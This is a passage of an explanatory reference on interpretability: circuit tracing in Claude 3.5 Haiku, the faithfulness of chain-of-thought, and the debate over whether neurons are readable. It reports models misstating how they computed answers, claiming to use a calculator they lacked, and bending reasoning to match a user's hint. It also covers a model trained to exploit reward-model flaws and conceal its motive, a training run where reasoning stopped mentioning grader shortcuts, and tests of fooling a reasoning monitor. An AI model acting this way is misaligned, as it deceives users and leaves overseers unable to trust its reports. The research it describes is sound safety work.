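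Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for Haiku and for a small research model with 18 layers. The largest ones had these properties:

| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Only about one in 128,000 of Haiku's features is active for each token, so it is feasible to examine the active ones. But the features don't capture roughly a fifth of the variation in the neuron blocks' outputs.

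### Building an attribution graph

When researchers replaced every neuron block with the transcoder's predictions, the errors in each layer affected the next. The resulting model chose the same next token as the research model in only 50 percent of test cases. These cases were fairly difficult, because the researchers left out tokens that the research model predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

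To explain a single answer, they therefore build a local replacement model, which applies to only one prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the output of each neuron block.
2. Replace the neurons with the transcoder's features, and add back whatever the features miss as "error nodes". The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original.
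3. Keep the attention weights fixed at their recorded values. Before the threshold, each feature is now a weighted sum of earlier features, the tokens in the prompt and the errors.
4. Draw a node for each active feature, token, error and likely output. Connect them with arrows that show how much each node contributes to later ones.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
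6. Label the remaining features by hand and group those with similar roles.

The result is an attribution graph. In an invented example, a feature for saying "Austin" receives 3 units of input from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital and 1 from error nodes. The feature is active if the total of 6 is above its threshold. The graph does not explain the sixth of the input that comes from error nodes.

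Like the formula for one loan applicant in the lending network, this explanation is local. It matches the model's output exactly for one prompt but may be wrong for another. Even for the first prompt, the original model could have reached the same output in a different way, so the researchers test their graphs by altering features in that model.

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Removing the less important parts usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, while the share of the behavior explained falls by about 20 percent. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues measured completeness, which is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. By comparison, the largest tree in Piltaver and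 colleagues' experiment had 20 nodes, and its tests had clear names that nobody had to work out from examples.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It could have first identified the state and then its capital, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

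The graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and the features for saying a capital then together activated features for saying "Austin". In the second, the Dallas features connected directly to "Austin", so "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a correct but incomplete account of the computation.

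The researchers then changed groups of features in Haiku itself:

| Change | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for saying a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate California features | Sacramento |

The researchers obtained the California features by running Haiku on the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". Replacing the Texas features with these resembles the activation patching that Wang and colleagues used in GPT-2 small, but it changes an identifiable idea instead of the whole output of an attention head. If Haiku had relied only on the direct link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced Sacramento.

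The intermediate features also behaved as the graph predicted. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital. The researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which made it harder to fit the labels to the results.

However, these tests are coarse. To suppress a feature, the researchers pushed it below zero, to a value it would never normally have. They usually changed several features at once, and tried different layers until they found where the effect was largest. The results are good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step for Texas, but weaker evidence for the exact strength of each arrow.

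Tracing can also show researchers that their expectations were wrong. When Haiku wrote the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, activating the features for a word the researchers had chosen made Haiku end the line with that word 70 percent of the time. But they found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right features.

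### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgment, not a score on a fixed test. The examples they published are successes, and even for these they explain only a small fraction of what the model did.

An experienced researcher can often spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the graph as a whole in one or two hours. Confirming that understanding by experiment can take longer, and someone must first train the transcoder. This is still faster than the work on the modular addition network, but each graph explains only one token. At one or two hours per token, analyzing a 300-token reply would take 300 to 600 hours, although many of the tokens would be of little interest.

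Other groups have since rebuilt the method. According to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a public program for tracing circuits supports open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and the research group EleutherAI has released another. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies the method to a narrower case. Because Haiku's parameters are secret, outsiders can test the method on open models but cannot verify the Haiku traces.

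### What the graphs leave out

The method takes the model's attention weights as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the new "Sally" to the earlier one but doesn't show that attention picked out the earlier one because it followed "Aunt". Wang and colleagues had already identified induction heads that do this in GPT-2 small, so in this case the newer method explains less than older ones.

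Attention causes a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature active after "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

An earlier paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), approached this problem by studying attention heads directly in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. Activation patching and similar methods still worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and neuron blocks that determined the output. Some of the heads seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, such as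 first or second. But when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random labels, this explanation covered only part of what the heads did. They could therefore describe the function of the parts they had found only for a narrow range of questions.

The error nodes are another gap. Haiku refused a partly scrambled request to write malware. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how Haiku had recognized the request as harmful.

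Graphs also show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku invents a fact about someone, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but an ordinary graph does not show them.

Training a larger transcoder reduces the errors but can make features too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that each feature was active in only some of them. The features became more specialized as the transcoder grew. The researchers handle this by grouping related features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

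The cross-layer design can hide steps too. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The resulting graph was easier to read, but it no longer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other. The original model may work that way.

Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. An attribution graph can show that a feature contributed to an answer, but it can't rule out other contributions. By contrast, someone who reads the three rules for the Florida records can be certain that race is not one of their conditions.

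### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is one of the few tasks where researchers can describe Haiku's features precisely, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, the graph contains parallel paths:

- **Approximate size:** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

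The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. A path of medium precision also contributes.

The middle steps work like entries in a table. One feature, for instance, is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such features. Before its threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly is the sum of a contribution from the first and a contribution from the second. Write f(1, 4) for its value when the numbers are 1 and 4. Then

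f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. Suppose this feature is meant to detect sums of 5, so f(1, 4) and f(2, 3) are both positive. Then at least one value on the right must also be positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore can't detect a sum in one step, and has to recognize combinations of inputs first.

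Altering the features mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no visible sum. In a list of references, Haiku used it to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who labeled the feature from a few such texts could easily misunderstand it, and the researchers at first mistook a feature of this kind for one that detects sums ending in 5.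 They noticed the mistake because arithmetic can be checked completely. They expect such mistakes to be more common for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of request that a model may refuse.

### How Haiku says it adds them

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same approximate and last-digit features as before.

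"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that training explains the mismatch between how Haiku adds and how it says it adds. Haiku learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until its sums were right, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Nothing in training requires those explanations to draw on the way Haiku adds. The soybean experts had a similar problem, since their account of how they diagnosed diseases worked less well than rules learned from their diagnoses.

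Haiku's reply is a plausible but unfaithful post hoc explanation. A user who saw only the reply would have had no reason to doubt it. This one example doesn't establish how often models misdescribe themselves.

This kind of error can't occur with a decision tree if the program prints the tests it carried out. In the lending tree, the path "two or more missed payments, income below 60, refuse" is the whole computation for that applicant, and a program like Shapiro's self-commenting facility can turn it into sentences.

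A tree can offer only a printed path, which does not explain to an applicant what counts as a missed payment or why the lender cares about it. A language model can define terms, answer follow-up questions and adapt its answer to the reader. It will also answer questions about changing a fact, which people struggled with most in the experiments with rules. These abilities make its explanations easier to understand, but not more faithful.

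### Reasoning written before the answer

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these steps can affect the answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. However, the model computes each token internally, and the text may not show why it produced a given step.

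Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed that it had done this calculation.

In the second case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the number was probably a guess.

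The third problem also asked Haiku to multiply this cosine by 5, but the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the user's answer by 5 and then presented the result as a step towards 4. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic compares this with how Haiku writes a rhyme, choosing the last word first and then finding a line that leads to it.

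The researchers checked the difference by changing the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at whatever the user suggested. In the square root problem, it always found 8 and reached the correct answer. This check doesn't require access to the model's internal values, so a user can sometimes discover unfaithful reasoning by asking again with a different hint.

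These three cases were simple, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. They also could not explain why Haiku attended to the hint, because the method does not trace attention.

### Reasons that a model has learned not to mention

Training can teach a model to leave its reasons out of its explanations. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contained chocolate. They also penalized the model for mentioning these flaws, so it did not reveal its motives when users asked.

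Lindsey and colleagues traced this model and found a feature for the reward models' flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would start an unrequested extra poem, another of the supposed preferences, from about 48 to 12 percent. The trace revealed a motive that the model would not state, but the researchers already knew about it, which made the features much easier to find and interpret.

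Developers can cause the same kind of silence by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying the grader without solving the task, accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

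| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's reasoning alone would have suggested that it was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from one small run and relies partly on indirect signs of shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

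The penalty works against faithfulness because a model can avoid it either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. A decision tree's printed path doesn't have this weakness, because no one can train the path separately from the decision. The nearest equivalent for a tree would be an expert rewriting Shapiro's questions to hide what the code tested.

### When written reasoning is useful evidence

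Written reasoning is more reliable when a model can't solve the task without it. METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models, summarizes experiments on this by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In one, a model had to answer a difficult biology, chemistry or physics question while making its written reasoning appear to be about a different one of these subjects. A second model then looked for signs of the deception. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to fool it without help, and METR found that Claude and GPT models struggled too. A model that needs the text to work out its answer has limited freedom to write something else. Haiku didn't need written steps to add 36 and 59, so its explanation could be wrong without affecting the sum.

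Models can differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning, and these differences may go unnoticed. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this control. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

Even imperfect written reasoning has practical advantages over a trace. It is available for every answer a model reasons about, not just a quarter of them, and people can read it without a transcoder or training in interpretability. Companies can also have a second model read far more of it than people could. At the end of Google's training run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a reader would have caught many that might have been hard to notice in the solutions alone.

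If a model writes in its reasoning that it will skip a test because the grader won't notice, that is strong evidence of a problem, and researchers can check whether the solution skips the test. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behavior, which is when people need monitoring most.

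Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth generally runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets it do more of its reasoning internally, so a task that once required written steps may no longer need them.

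## Whether neurons become harder to read as language models grow

The transcoder for Haiku replaced the model's neurons with new features because most researchers believed the neurons were too hard to read. Two projects from 2023 had encouraged this belief. Nick Cammarata started one at OpenAI to explain the neurons of language models automatically, but even by its most generous measure, only about 1.7 percent of them were interpretable. In the other, Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer language model and concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

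In October 2026 Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, took the opposite view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that most neurons in modern language models are readable and that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Over the next six weeks, other researchers published tests, partial confirmations and objections. They measured two different things: how readable a typical neuron is, and how many neurons a person would have to read.

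### The neuron for cats and cars

Many early studies of neurons used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Superposition was the leading explanation for such neurons.

Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the evidence. Researchers used to study a neuron by having a program generate the image that activated it most. The training pictures contained so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur, and researchers mistook these for what the neuron responded to. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most. Pointed fox faces, flames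 and the spray from a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

The other well-known example was a circuit in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. According to the new analysis, those neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, including cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

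Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars.

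In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were readable but had broader roles. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each responded to curves at a different angle. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage of neurons, each neuron in the smaller layer should have combined unrelated things.

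These results are compatible with those from Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which stored unrelated features in overlapping directions. Its five features had nothing in common, so it had no related ones to merge. Pictures of real objects contain many related features, and a network may merge those before it combines unrelated ones. An image classifier also has a much narrower task than a language model, so Cammarata needed separate evidence about text.

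### One main job for each pole

In the lending network, a neuron's output was never below zero. A neuron in a current language model multiplies two numbers that it computes from its inputs, so its output can be positive or negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and examines the two separately, because they can have different roles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that

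- roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7 percent had two related jobs
- 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

Cammarata reports similar findings for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The offshoots are central to the argument. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step extended the one before it. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization.

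The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so a rater who includes weak responses will find more jobs than one who ignores them. The measuring tool also made mistakes. It used only the text before each response, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron often became active when the next word was "boat". Cammarata treats the percentage as rough and warns against relying on its exact value.

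Recursive generalization is also a flexible explanation. Leiphone's example is a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. People can connect almost any two things in a few such steps, so a chain found afterwards is weak evidence that the neuron is coherent. Watching neurons change during training, as Cammarata did, gives better evidence because it shows whether the steps happened in that order. Even then, a neuron with many offshoots needs a longer description than one with none.

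The 1.7 and 90 percent figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the rise does not show that neurons have become 50 times easier to read.

### Descriptions that predict a neuron's activity

Anyone can check whether a description predicts what a neuron does, whereas judging whether it sounds coherent is partly a matter of taste. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such checks with Cammarata on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts. For each token, the model uses one shared expert and a few others chosen by a component called the router. Neurons in the remaining experts are not used for that token.

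The researchers first tested how many of the active neurons matter. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, set the rest to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss on ordinary text rose by 2.9 percent.

A 2.9 percent rise in loss is small. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻² = 13.5 percent. Raising that loss by 2.9 percent, to 2.058, lowers the probability to 12.8 percent. Most weak activations therefore contribute little on average, though they may matter a great deal for a few tokens.

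Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases in which the neuron played the same role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

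Finally, AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

| Test of the description | Result | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A language model uses it to predict whether the neuron will activate in a passage | 95% correct | Random text |
| A language model uses it to guess the neuron's value at each token | Undoes 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off | The most damage that the researchers consider restorable |
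| A language model uses it to write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than in any existing text examined | A collection of 10 billion tokens |

The third result is impressive because the description had to work on text that did not exist before. The first is less demanding than it looks because a passage about Colorado is easy to distinguish from a random one. Distinguishing it from a passage about Utah would be much harder.

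A description that scores 95 percent can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a neuron activates in one passage out of 1,000, and its description gives the right answer for 95 percent of the passages where the neuron activates and 95 percent of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron activates. It would also wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so the neuron would activate in fewer than 2 percent of the passages it picked out.

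The simulation score applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that these have most of the influence on later parts of the model and are the easiest to describe. That helps anyone who wants to know a neuron's main role, but an unusual answer from the model might depend on many weak activations.

### What neurons add to the model's calculation

Most earlier studies described a neuron by the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines how a neuron affects the model's output. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its current value, to the list that represents a token, so researchers can ask which words or concepts this addition makes more likely. Shone did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic.

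One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active in two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a program that cracks passwords (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron made "John" more likely. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron did not mention the name. Some neurons may therefore seem polysemantic because researchers examine only their inputs.

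Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which would make a neuron's description useful beyond its own layer.

Shone and Dunlap also examined how models recall facts. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to explain factual recall one neuron at a time in *Fact Finding* (2023), but could not work out how the neurons memorized the facts. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Someone inspecting the model might therefore recognize what most of the neurons contribute without finding any single neuron that holds the answer.

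In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons for practical safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Increasing a neuron's contribution changed a model's behavior about as well as methods that require training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. People can therefore use individual neurons without understanding the whole network.

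Superposition might still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. Those lists have to carry information from many neurons in limited space, so they need compression more than the neurons do. If the neurons used superposition as well, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Work on small artificial networks supports this prediction. If it is correct, a model can use superposition and still have readable neurons.

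### The number of neurons needed in 23 models

None of these findings establishes what happens as language models grow, because Tigges and colleagues tested how many activations they could remove in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026) repeated that test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group let each model's loss rise by at most 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

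Seventeen of the models were dense, which in this context means that all of their neurons process every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew by a factor of

36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

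It rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The other families show the same pattern over narrower ranges of size. The last column converts each rise into the average increase for a doubling of the number of parameters:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Increase per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
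| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but needs only about a fifth as many neurons per parameter. However, the number of neurons matters more than the share to a person who wants to read them. At five seconds per description, reading the neurons for a single token would take about 19 hours if there were 14,000 and almost 400 hours if there were 286,000.

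These counts are upper limits. The procedure keeps the most strongly activated neurons, but some of them may contribute little to a particular prediction, so a better selection method might need fewer. A researcher who wants to explain only one feature of an answer may also not need every neuron that contributes to the prediction. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits built from neurons can be small, and inneratom-ai credits that work.

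Despite its title, the study does not test Cammarata's claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for each token even if every one of them had a simple description. inneratom-ai plans a separate study in which raters label the neurons. So far, the evidence that individual neurons remain readable in larger models comes mainly from Cammarata's image models and from audits of several language models. Repeated measurements with a fixed standard provide the evidence that larger models need more neurons.

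### What the router does to the measurements

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison. The 7.8 percent figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out the shared expert, whose neurons Tigges and colleagues kept in full. When inneratom-ai included them, the same procedure kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons in each layer, since (320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) is 18 percent. With all the active neurons ranked together, the model needed only 12 percent of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

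The router may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If it sends an expert only legal texts, for example, that expert's neurons can respond only to legal texts, even if they would respond to other texts too. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups that a standard program formed by similarity. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups.

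It is not clear whether the router also accounts for the neurons' selectivity in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. That router's choices depend much less on which token it receives, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model. If it does, a full description of a neuron would have to include how the router chooses the neuron's expert. Dense models have no router, so this problem doesn't affect the results for them, including Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B.

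### From readable neurons to a readable model

Some researchers think the new results change little. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

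Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because naming a part is much easier than explaining how the parts work together. In the lending network, a reader needs the weights, not just the names "capacity to repay" and "signs of trouble", to see that a third missed payment matters less than a second one. The chess experts who could make no sense of ID3's tree probably also struggled to see how its parts worked together.

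The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of neurons. Fourteen thousand neurons form about 98 million pairs, and 286,000 form about 41 billion. Many pairs have no direct connection or no important effect on each other, but someone has to find out which pairs matter.

Small errors in the descriptions can also accumulate. Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons from their descriptions and recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage. If descriptions replaced all the neurons at once, each layer would receive slightly wrong values from the layers before it, as happened when Ameisen and colleagues replaced every neuron block with a transcoder. Neuron descriptions also leave out attention, which performed most of the computation that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small.

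There is some direct evidence that meaningful parts can combine in unexpected ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behavior. Each vector steered the model towards a particular task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Another vector had four different effects at four different strengths.

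A neuron's output acts much like a small steering vector, so the sum of several readable outputs might also have an effect that none of their descriptions suggests. But Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows only that such combinations are possible, not that they are common among a model's own neurons. Hewitt also acknowledges that simple addition often works well. Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter, and has said some readers took the essay's claims too far.

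### Whether the data set the difficulty

Another objection concerns the texts on which researchers test their descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want explanations of language models mainly to anticipate unexpected behavior. A description that works on familiar text may not help much with this. At a minimum, a description should help people predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt would.

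testingthewaters proposes testing the descriptions on several kinds of unusual text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words and phrases
- rare tokens known to cause strange behavior
- the instructions that developers use to shape a model's character
- prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

This demand is reasonable because descriptions learned from a limited set of cases can fail on others. AQ's first description of purple seed stain distinguished that disease only from the others in its examples. Similarly, a neuron that seems to respond only to Colorado in ordinary text might also respond to a string of random words, which a test on ordinary text would not reveal. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write new text to activate neurons, but the agents wrote it to match the descriptions, so it was unlikely to expose responses that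 the descriptions had missed.

Broad training data could also make a model harder to explain by giving it more to learn, most clearly more facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, note that language models store facts almost as efficiently as information theory allows, using roughly F log F parameters, up to a constant factor, to store F facts. The logarithm appears because picking out one answer takes more information when there are more possible answers. Choosing among 1,000 answers takes about 10 bits, so storing 1,000 facts takes about 10,000 bits. Choosing among a million takes about 20 bits, so storing a million facts takes about 20 million bits, 2,000 times as much.

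Garcia and colleagues can also construct, without training, a block of neurons that stores a chosen set of facts. They know exactly how such a block works, and the general method for building one is short, but it doesn't include the facts themselves. Unlike the addition network's 12,769 sums, which all follow from one formula, the capitals of countries have to be listed one by one. If a model stores unrelated facts about as compactly as possible, a complete account of what it knows can't be much shorter than a list of those facts.

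Such an account would be long but not necessarily difficult. An encyclopedia is too long for most people to read, but anyone can look up one entry. If a model's knowledge worked like this, broad training data would mainly add entries. The model would be harder to understand if an answer depended on many entries at once, as Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts suggests it often does.

Model size and breadth of data probably work together, because a larger model can learn more of the detail in its data. Cammarata's larger image models had more specialized neurons than the smaller ones, so a full description of them would be longer even if the training pictures were the same. Language models in the same family generally learn from similar kinds of text, yet the larger ones needed more neurons for each token. Researchers could separate the two effects by training networks of the same size on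 narrow and broad collections of text, then comparing how readable the neurons are and how many neurons each prediction needs.

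## How hard it is, in theory, to explain trees, forests and networks

Explanations of language models have been hard to find so far, but a better method could still make them easier to find. Theorists try to prove how fast the work of finding an explanation must grow with the size of the model, whatever the method. To do this, they first have to replace the vague word "explanation" with precise questions about a single output.

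### Three questions about one loan

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines three such questions for models with yes-or-no inputs. The lending tree from the start of this reference is such a model if its inputs are M (two or more missed payments), D (debt above 20) and I (income of at least 60). The lender makes the loan if M and I are both true, or if M and D are both false. All three are false for the original applicant, so the lender makes the loan.

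- **Smallest change:** How few inputs would have to change to reverse the output? Here one is enough, since a debt above 20 would lead to a refusal.
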